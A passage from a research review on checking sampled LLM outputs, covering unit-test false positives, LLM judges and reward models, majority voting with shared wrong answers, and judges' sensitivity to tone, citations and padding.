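A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, although running it seems a safer check than reading it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to label each program correct or incorrect. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program returned them but cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

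A program that passed was more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written it. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o by sampling more, because extra attempts raise the chance that some program passes but not the chance that a passing program is correct. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The larger tests may also have missed errors, and if so, the true shares of wrong programs are higher.

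Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong one, and gave zero for submitting nothing. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was not to try at all. With no penalty, more attempts could only help. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a good deal between model families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

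The wrong programs that passed also followed style instructions in the prompt, such as using certain names or commenting each line, less often than correct programs did. So appearance can carry some information about correctness, and a verifier that reads only the text may benefit from using it.

### A pass after many failures

Extra attempts become risky because a question that has already produced many failures is more likely to be hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the problems as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

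If the first attempt passes, these figures imply a 16% chance that the program is wrong. An attempt at an easy problem fails 0.13 × 0.75 = 9.75% of the time, compared with 65.25% for a hard one. By Bayes' rule, a failure on the first attempt therefore lowers the probability that the problem is easy from 58% to 17%. If the second attempt then passes, it has a 42% chance of being wrong. If the first two attempts fail and the third passes, that chance is 58%.

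Failed attempts before a pass matter only because the problem's difficulty is unknown. For a single problem with a fixed solve rate, a pass on the fiftieth attempt is as reliable as a pass on the first.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. If every solve rate is equally likely beforehand and exactly one of N attempts passes, the expected probability that the passing answer is wrong rises with N. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and has the same false positive rate on all questions, which isn't true of real verifiers. It would not apply, for example, to a verifier that was far stricter on hard questions.

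Rao and colleagues also tested the prediction on mathematics problems. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the key. They sorted the problems into three groups by whether the first accepted solution came on attempts 1–2, 3–4 or 5–8. Every problem also had at least one rejected solution. Three mathematicians with PhDs then graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group each came from.

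| First acceptance | Judged false by mathematicians | By DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | By Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts 1–2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| Attempts 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Attempts 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance. The difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but only one mathematician graded each answer. The two LLM judges graded 1,000 answers per group and found the same upward trend, but they flagged a much smaller share of the answers than the mathematicians did. A developer who relied on either judge to audit the accepted answers would have greatly underestimated how many were flawed.

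All of these answers had matched the key, so most of the "false" ones presumably reached the listed result by bad reasoning. Some keys were also incomplete. One problem asks for both the whole-number part of √2 and the reciprocal of its decimal part, but its key lists only the reciprocal. The error rate may therefore be well below 49% for a system that submits only a number. The 49% figure matters more when people will read the solution or developers will train on it.

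### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Iyengar reanalysed their data to find the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval+, this rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, ranking by false positive rate gave almost the same order as ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 for ten models on another set of programming problems.

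Iyengar calls this a replication of the original finding, which was that weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong. Both results are true, though they can sound like opposites, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose Vicuna-7B solved 20% of problems, GPT-4o solved 90%, and every correct program passed. At the measured false positive rates, about 6% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

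However, the models do not fail on the same problems. GPT-4o's few wrong programs may come mainly from problems with weak tests, which would raise its false positive rate even if its mistakes were no subtler than Vicuna's. Zhou and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their study of 15 models checking one another's answers. To compare how well verifiers caught mistakes, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per problem from each model.

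The effect remained, and it was large. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, the stronger models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The weaker models contradicted themselves, which the verifier could detect more easily. Errors in the answer keys might explain a little of the difference, because a strong model's answer is more likely to be right even when it is marked wrong, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 51 percentage points.

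The benefit of a stronger verifier is limited. Models that solve more problems are generally better at checking them, but on hard mathematics problems, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the answers, discarding those the verifier rejected raised accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, even with GPT-4o as the verifier. On very easy and very hard problems, GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

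Verification is most useful when the generator is fairly weak. On mathematics problems with an average solve rate of 70% to 80%, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B. Keeping only the answers that GPT-4o accepted reduced the gap to 2.5 points. With a good verifier, a developer may therefore get most of the benefit of a larger generator while using a smaller one, at least on problems of moderate difficulty.

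For reward models, some of this apparent leniency comes from the cut-off. Iyengar compared answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on MATH-500, using 19 reward models. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher overall, whether right or wrong. A developer who changes generators can correct for that by measuring again and moving the cut-off, but unit tests and yes-or-no judges have no cut-off to move.

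### Eight judges with the same blind spots

Iyengar also used stored verdicts from eight LLM judges, which had each read 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.8.

The judges also tended to accept the same wrong answers. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted half of the wrong answers independently, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. The verdicts alone can't show whether these answers looked especially convincing or the judges lacked the same mathematical knowledge.

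Asking more judges did not meaningfully improve success. Iyengar simulated repeated calls by drawing a judge at random each time and following the majority. Going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the questions, although the average ceiling hardly moved, and success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

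On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the same procedure worked. Nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call did, and 7% more correct ones. The gain in success grew with the number of candidates:

| Candidates per question | Gain from nine judge calls instead of one, GPQA |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 points |
| 16 | 3.3 points |
| 64 | 4.8 points |

These gains don't account for the budget that the extra calls use. Iyengar also compared policies under a fixed budget in which one judge call counted the same as one new candidate. On GPQA, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best policy, while always using one scored 2.6 points below. Extra judge calls can improve the choice and still be a worse use of the budget than sampling more candidates.

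A developer also could not have used the judges' average error rates to predict the gain. A forecast based on them put the gain at 10.0 points for 64 candidates, about twice the real figure, because the error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. A forecast that kept each question's candidates and verdicts together gave 4.6 points.

The best selector on one benchmark can be a poor one on another. Weaver combines reward models and judges into a single score. Submitting the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method reached only about 43%, while a single judge call reached 46% to 49%. The same generator produced the candidates in both cases, so a developer who had tested only on mathematics would have chosen the worse selector for GPQA's science questions.

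### Good scores and bad choices

A verifier can lower accuracy when there is only one candidate to submit, as the success formula predicts. Iyengar measured the loss on 492 real software issues, each with 22 stored attempts by a coding agent. A language model read each attempted fix and estimated the probability that it was right. Submitting one attempt per issue unchecked resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting it only if the estimate was at least 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the filter discarded some correct fixes and left those issues with no submission.

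Counting an empty submission as a failure is the least favorable way to score the filter. A software team might prefer no fix to a wrong one, and under the scoring that Stroebl and colleagues used, the same filter could be worthwhile. With more attempts, submitting the one with the highest estimate beat every fixed cut-off that Iyengar tried, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. Best-of-N did not show the sharp fall that theory allows with up to 16 attempts, but it could still appear with more.

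The same data show why a verifier's overall accuracy can be misleading. When one correct and one wrong fix were drawn at random from the whole collection, the correct one had the higher estimate 79% of the time. When both were for the same issue, the figure was 75%. The verifier gave higher estimates to easy issues, where more fixes are correct, and this raised only the first figure.

Selecting answers by a judge's scores can miss most of the available improvement. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality across all prompts, which many teams would consider good enough to use. Choosing by those scores gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to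 the same prompt.

Tests on pairs of answers can also overstate how well a judge will select from a larger set. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) examines judges of research agents, which search for evidence over many steps. The judges were less accurate at finding a verified run among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with one flawed run. Chance explains some of that drop, since a random guess is right half the time with two runs and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. But the drop was largest when judges had to compare long records of the agents' work and keep track of faults spread over many steps.

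### Older generators and newer studies

Many of the candidates in these studies come from models that are now old. Brown and colleagues used Llama 3, and Iyengar's judge results, published in October 2026, are based on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. Researchers reuse old candidates because labelling new ones is expensive. When they do sample new candidates, they often use small models. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), for example, used Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

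The exact error rates will not carry over to stronger models. The results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unchanged verifier would miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, but developers can use stronger verifiers too, and we cannot tell from old samples which change matters more. Forecasts of coverage based on older models are also unreliable. Iyengar used a few of the oldest of 175 software agents to predict how many issues the later ones would solve, and the forecasts from every method were far too low.

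*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that panels of three or four models from different families, with no special training, selected answers better than trained reward models did, even on the kinds of problem the reward models had been trained for. The share of the panel that agreed also helped indicate when to abstain. The method failed on some GPQA questions, where models from different developers unanimously chose the same wrong answer.

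## Majority voting and shared wrong answers

Majority voting is unaffected by style, but it fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. In that case, drawing more samples makes the failure more certain.

### Self-consistency and the jury theorem

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They showed a model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, sampled 40 solutions to each new problem, and chose the most common final answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% for a single answer at temperature 0 to 74.4%. UL2, a much smaller model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

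The method needs no training and no second model. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on a final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible when mistakes lead to many different numbers, but less so for the divisibility question, where every solution that subtracts the overlap only once arrives at 67.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, considered majority voting by a jury choosing between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the result in modern form. If jurors are right or wrong independently, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows. If jurors are wrong more often than right, a larger jury does worse.

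List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to votes among many options. If each voter is more likely to pick the correct option than any one wrong option, the correct option's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, even if it gets less than half the votes. When voters pick the correct option 40% of the time and two wrong ones 35% and 25% of the time, the correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters and 96.5% of the time with 1,001. The chance of winning rises much more slowly when the options are close. At 34%, 33% and 33%, the correct option wins only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

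### More samples find the most common answer

When a vote uses repeated samples from one model, the samples are independent draws, and the model has a fixed probability of reaching each final answer to a given question. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

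Suppose a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 30%. In the first case, one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, and the remaining 30% is spread over answers that almost never repeat. In the second case, fourteen wrong answers have a probability of 5% each. The table shows how often a vote picks the correct answer if ties are broken at random.

| Samples (N) | Coverage | Vote against one wrong answer at 40% | Vote against fourteen wrong answers at 5% each |
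|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% | 68% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 22% | 99% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 2% | nearly 100% |

In the first case, voting over a few samples helps slightly because it discards the scattered answers. Beyond that, extra samples mostly make the 40% answer more certain to win. In the second case, the model is no better at the question, but voting works almost perfectly because its mistakes are spread out.

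The solve rate and coverage are identical in both cases, so a developer can't use them to predict whether voting will succeed. The vote shares don't help either, because with 300 samples both cases have a clear winner, and the wrong answer wins with a larger share (about 40%) than the correct one does (about 30%).

As the number of samples grows, majority-vote accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. Accuracy therefore levels off, while coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, keeps rising.

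### Losses on most questions, gains on average

Voting can make a model less accurate on most questions while raising its average score. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions. The paper compares the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each question.

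| Model | Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | Average accuracy, one sample | Average accuracy, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 34.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

The two results are compatible because voting usually loses less accuracy on the questions it hurts than it gains on the questions it helps. Suppose that on six of ten questions the model is right 15% of the time and its most common answer is wrong, while on the other four it is right 60% of the time. A single sample has an average accuracy of 33%. A vote over many samples gets the first six wrong and the other four right, for an average of 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 15 points on each of the six questions and raises it by 40 points on each of the other four.

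Majority voting fails in the long run only if some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. The correct answer's probability must then be below 50%, so voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 points. With four options, the correct answer can win with a probability just above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's most extreme results were close to these limits, with worst losses of 47 and 46 points and largest gains of 66 and 70.

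Most of this harm falls on questions that the model would usually have got wrong anyway. A developer who wants the highest total score should still use majority voting, but someone who asks a single hard question cannot assume that more samples will make the answer more reliable. The Llama result is weaker evidence than the Qwen one, since a model with 27.3% accuracy on four-option questions is barely better than guessing.

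Ideally, a system would vote only on the questions where voting helps, but the level of agreement among samples was a poor guide to which questions those were. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% when the leading answer had only 25% to 50% of the votes.

Bahuguna also tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise held a 64-sample vote. For Qwen, this gave 36.8% accuracy, almost the same as always holding the 64-sample vote, with 63% as many samples. Using the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question would have given 48.6%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the same samples were used to pick the number and to score it.

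### Answers that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, all the samples agree on a wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more samples, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

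Methods that treat disagreement as a warning missed these errors. One such method measures how widely the meanings of the sampled answers vary. On SciQ answers from Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent. Random guessing would score 50%. The drop follows partly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected self-consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. More importantly, larger models did not make fewer self-consistent errors.

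Strong agreement on a wrong answer is also common in GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than those Bahuguna tested. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples collected by 53 people, who drew 50 for each question they were assigned. GPT-4.1's agreement reached about 80% or more on 77% of its GPQA entries, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those.

A wrong consensus could simply mean that the model has a strong preference for one wrong answer. Alternatively, the samples in a batch might agree more than independent draws would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on questions for which they had several batches of samples:

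1. They set aside one batch in which a wrong answer had won.
2. They estimated the probability of each answer from the other batches.
3. They simulated independent votes with those probabilities and kept the simulated batches in which a wrong answer won.
4. They compared the winning answer's average share of the vote in the simulated and real batches.

The simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement for five open-weight models on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition. The ratio of simulated to real agreement was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the small excess over 1 matches the bias expected from estimating each probability from only a few batches. So the independent-draws account used in the two worked cases above fits these models well, but it does not explain why a model prefers a particular wrong answer.

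For GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. These samples came from Ding's study, in which each participant wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences may have changed from one batch to the next. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for such changes, their simulation more than accounted for the gap on AIME. The difference may therefore come from how the samples were collected rather than from the model, but there is no way to tell which from these data.

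### Reasoning makes errors rarer and more alike

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. This could affect voting by reducing the number of errors or by changing how widely the remaining errors are spread across different wrong answers. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one doesn't isolate either effect, because the two usually also differ in size and training.

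Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, are the same in both modes. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem in each mode. The study collected 74,944 samples in total, including those from four other models.

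To measure how concentrated the errors were, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the same problem's samples are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. The ten candidates for the divisibility question include seven wrong ones: four say 67, two say 83 and one says 34. The index is (4×3 + 2×1 + 1×0)/(7×6) = 14/42, or one third. It would be 0 if all seven differed and 1 if all seven matched.

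The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

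If reasoning had no effect, all ten comparisons would show an increase about once in a thousand times. This figure overstates the evidence, because the comparisons come from only two sets of weights and several of the differences could individually be due to chance. Still, the consistent direction is hard to dismiss.

Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the two modes fail on different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model produced at least two wrong answers on 25 problems with reasoning on and on 117 with it off. The errors that remain with reasoning on might come from problems where one wrong answer is unusually easy to reach. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to test.

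On multiple-choice questions, some agreement may come from a preference for options in certain positions. Althoubi reports that in Ding's study, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Althoubi argues that such a preference can't explain the Qwen3 result, because the weights and prompts were the same in both modes. Reasoning could strengthen the preference, but that would not explain the rise on the three mathematics sets, which have no options.

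Concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which voting can go wrong. Voting almost never picked a wrong answer when most samples were correct, so it is at risk mainly when fewer than half are correct. Turning reasoning on reduced the average share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the share fell in all ten comparisons.

The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, majority voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning models and the others. It added 1.1 percentage points to the accuracy of the reasoning models and 3.5 to that of the others, because the reasoning models had far fewer errors to correct.

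Althoubi also separately examined problems on which only a minority of samples were correct. Voting found the correct answer on 9.8% of these for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance. Reasoning makes a model more accurate with or without a vote, but when a reasoning model gets a question wrong, its samples are more likely to agree on the same mistake.

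### Votes across different models

A vote among different models can correct an error that one model makes consistently, which drawing more samples from that model cannot. If one model usually answers 67 when the correct answer is 51, other models may answer 51 and outvote it. This helps less when the models often give the same wrong answer.

Suppose N models each answer a share p of questions correctly, and every pair has correlation r between being right and being right. The share of correct votes then has variance

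p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)r).

With independent models, r is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/N. A correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller group of independent models, of size

N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

For 64 models with r = 0.2, this effective number is 64/13.6, or about 4.7. Adding more models can never raise it above 1/r, which is 5 here. If each model is right on 60% of two-option questions, a majority vote of 64 independent models would be right about 95% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 68%. The comparison is only a rough guide, because groups of models with the same correlation can share their errors in different patterns.

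This correlation is measured across questions. Repeated samples from one model also look correlated across questions, since they all tend to be right on easy ones and wrong on hard ones, but they are independent once the question is fixed. A thousand samples on one question therefore count as a thousand votes, and they identify the model's most likely answer very reliably. If that answer is wrong, the vote will usually be wrong too, and the effective-number formula does not describe this error.

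The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same difficulty for human juries. Shared evidence makes jurors' votes dependent, and the usual remedy is to restore independence by treating that evidence as fixed. But some evidence is misleading, and when it is, most jurors will probably be wrong. This makes both of Condorcet's assumptions hard to satisfy at once.

How often models share mistakes depends on the questions and on how the overlap is counted. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, meaning it repeated the same mistake in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B also repeated that mistake in every sample on only 9.6% of these questions, so comparing answers with a second model could often have signaled a possible error. The 9.6% is a share of all these questions, including those Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly.

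*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports much more overlap. Fifteen models each answered 305 four-option questions once. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With only three wrong options, some matches would occur by chance, but far fewer than that. A majority vote among the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

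Whether majority voting helps depends on the comparison. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help, but the 15 models averaged about 75% and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who did not know which model was best. Shared errors still lowered the vote's accuracy. If the models had made errors independently, with the same average accuracy, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time. The vote also weighted the weakest model, at 57.7%, the same as the strongest, so shared mistakes do not explain all of its shortfall against Gemini.

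The 98.4% coverage alone is little evidence that the models collectively know the answer, although Manrique and colleagues treat it as a sign that they do. Fifteen blind guesses at each question would reach 98.7%.

Models that read one another's answers before voting are even less independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which several small models exchange answers and criticism. Instead of taking a vote, the paper's method merges matching reasoning steps into a tree and has a judge compare the branches wherever the reasoning splits. The judge sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.

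This raised accuracy over majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average across four such systems and four benchmarks. When the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, it recovered the correct answer on 65% of GSM8K cases and 82% of AMC cases. Majority voting fails on all of these cases by definition. The reasoning text contains useful evidence that voting discards. But a judge that reads it can also overturn a correct majority, which helps explain why the overall gain is much smaller than those recovery rates.

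### Matching the final answers

Because voting depends on matching final answers, Wang and colleagues limit their method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers. They suggest it could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two responses agree.

Such a measure is hard to find for many tasks. All candidate proofs of a theorem reach the same conclusion, so counting conclusions can't identify the valid proofs. Two correct programs may share almost no lines. A system can run them on the same inputs and vote on the outputs, but this compares them only on those inputs. For essays and for mathematical solutions that people will read, a system could vote on the conclusion but would still have to choose which text to submit.

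For short answers in words, Tan and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. The model's mistakes in reading the text can therefore affect the vote count.

Even numerical answers need careful extraction. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to end with "The answer is" and read the first number after it. In the divisibility example, suppose two candidates write "67", two write "67 numbers", and the program treats these as different answers. The votes for 67 split two and two, and 51 wins with three. The mistake happens to help here, but it could just as easily split the votes for a correct answer.

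Before cleaning, one model in Althoubi's data appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options. Removing responses that did not match any option reduced the number to four. Such unmatched responses distort measures of agreement by making a model's answers look more varied than they are.

Majority voting can't count a sample that reaches the token limit before giving an answer. Bahuguna tried to include Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, but got no usable answers with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and answers from only 59% of samples with a limit of 8,192. These trials covered at most eight questions each. If the reasoning that leads to one answer tends to be longer, dropping unfinished samples biases the vote against that answer.

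Majority voting also needs a rule for breaking ties. In the GPT-4.1 data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, first place was tied in 7.5% of the AIME batches, even with 50 votes in each, compared with 0.8% on GPQA. Their main analysis gave ties to the answer that came first in a fixed order, which on AIME can favour smaller numbers. Breaking ties at random removes that bias, though it barely changed their results.

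## Experiments that change only the style of an answer

Unlike a majority vote, which counts only final answers, LLM judges and reward models read the whole text. Researchers test whether headings, length or tone can change a verdict by altering one of these features, keeping the content the same, and running the judge again.

### Counting the verdicts a cue changes

In most of these experiments, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better answer. The experimenter then adds a cue, such as a citation or an angry tone, to one of the answers and asks the judge to choose again. The judge should give the same verdict if the cue leaves the content unchanged.

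But a judge may change its verdict even when it receives the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by sending every original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, minus the share that change when the original prompt is repeated.

In their worked example, a judge changes 10 of every 100 verdicts on a repeat, and a cue would change 20 by itself. Chance also switches about 2 of those 20 back to the original verdict and changes about 8 of the other 80. The experimenter sees 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts, subtracts 10, and gets an excess of 16 rather than 20. The measure can therefore understate a cue's effect. If chance changes verdicts as often on the altered prompts as on the repeats, the measure cannot overstate the effect.

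Subtracting the rate of changes on a plain repeat can make a large difference. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 14.8% of its verdicts, and Clef, a judge built on the same model but returning probabilities instead of text, changed 13.9%. On a plain repeat, Qwen changed about 9% and Clef changed none. The excess was therefore about 6 percentage points for Qwen and 14 for Clef, although their rates before subtraction were similar.

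### Judges of 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues used bias tests from CALM, a collection designed for LLM judges. They gave 13,251 altered prompts to five language models from 2026 and two older models from the original CALM study. The prompts testing tone and padding contained two answers to a mathematics or school science question. Both answers reached the correct result, but one was clearer and more coherent. The prompts testing citations and order contained a preferred and a rejected answer from public preference datasets.

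CALM adds most cues to the worse answer, where a judge's bias against a cue causes no mistakes because it favors the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also add citations and padding to the better answer, as CALM already did with emotional tones. The table gives the excess for swapping the order, then the share of verdicts for the better answer before and after it received each cue.

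| Judge | Order swapped, excess per 100 | Emotional tone | Invented citation | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 87% → 71% | 59% → 65% | 86% → 95% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 21 | 99% → 38% | 62% → 48% | 99% → 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 94% → 18% | 59% → 27% | 94% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 97% → 42% | 71% → 35% | 97% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 98% → 38% | 74% → 35% | 96% → 85% |
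| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 97% → 27% | 67% → 30% | 97% → 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 99% → 30% | 67% → 31% | 98% → 81% |

Position bias, the best-known fault of LLM judges, has almost disappeared from the 2026 models. The other three effects remain, and two have reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favored padding and citations, while the 2026 judges penalize both. When the worse answer carried the citation, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the better answer 94% of the time, up from 59%. This was mostly because Sol avoided the citation. When the better answer carried it, Sol chose that answer only 27% of the time.

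Some of these judges may have been right to distrust the answers, because the citations were all invented and some were absurd. One has Nelson Mandela commenting in 1994 on a bird leaving its nest. Only a test with real citations could settle whether the distrust was reasonable.

The emotional rewrites may also have changed more than tone. One angry version of a correct solution begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and the judge's prompt asks it to consider helpfulness, so a judge could have penalized the rudeness. Rudeness cannot be the whole explanation, since even a cheerful tone changed 44% of the median 2026 judge's verdicts, but the rewrites may have made the answers less clear. Most of the variation in the language models' reactions to tone came from differences between prompts, with some rewrites changing almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. The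 changed verdicts may therefore be due to particular rewrites as much as to the judges.

The padding result is easier to interpret because the padded answers repeat themselves without adding information, and the prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. The 2026 judges still chose a better answer 10 to 19 percentage points less often once it was padded.

These judges do pay attention to content. In another test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its result was still correct. Allowing for chance, the 2026 judges failed to react in 2 to 10% of cases, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the nonsense was blatant: one rewrite about the price of a pen mentions "quantum shopping" and unicorn horns. The test is therefore weak evidence that the judges would catch the early, plausible mistakes that strong models make.

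### Cheaper judges and older habits

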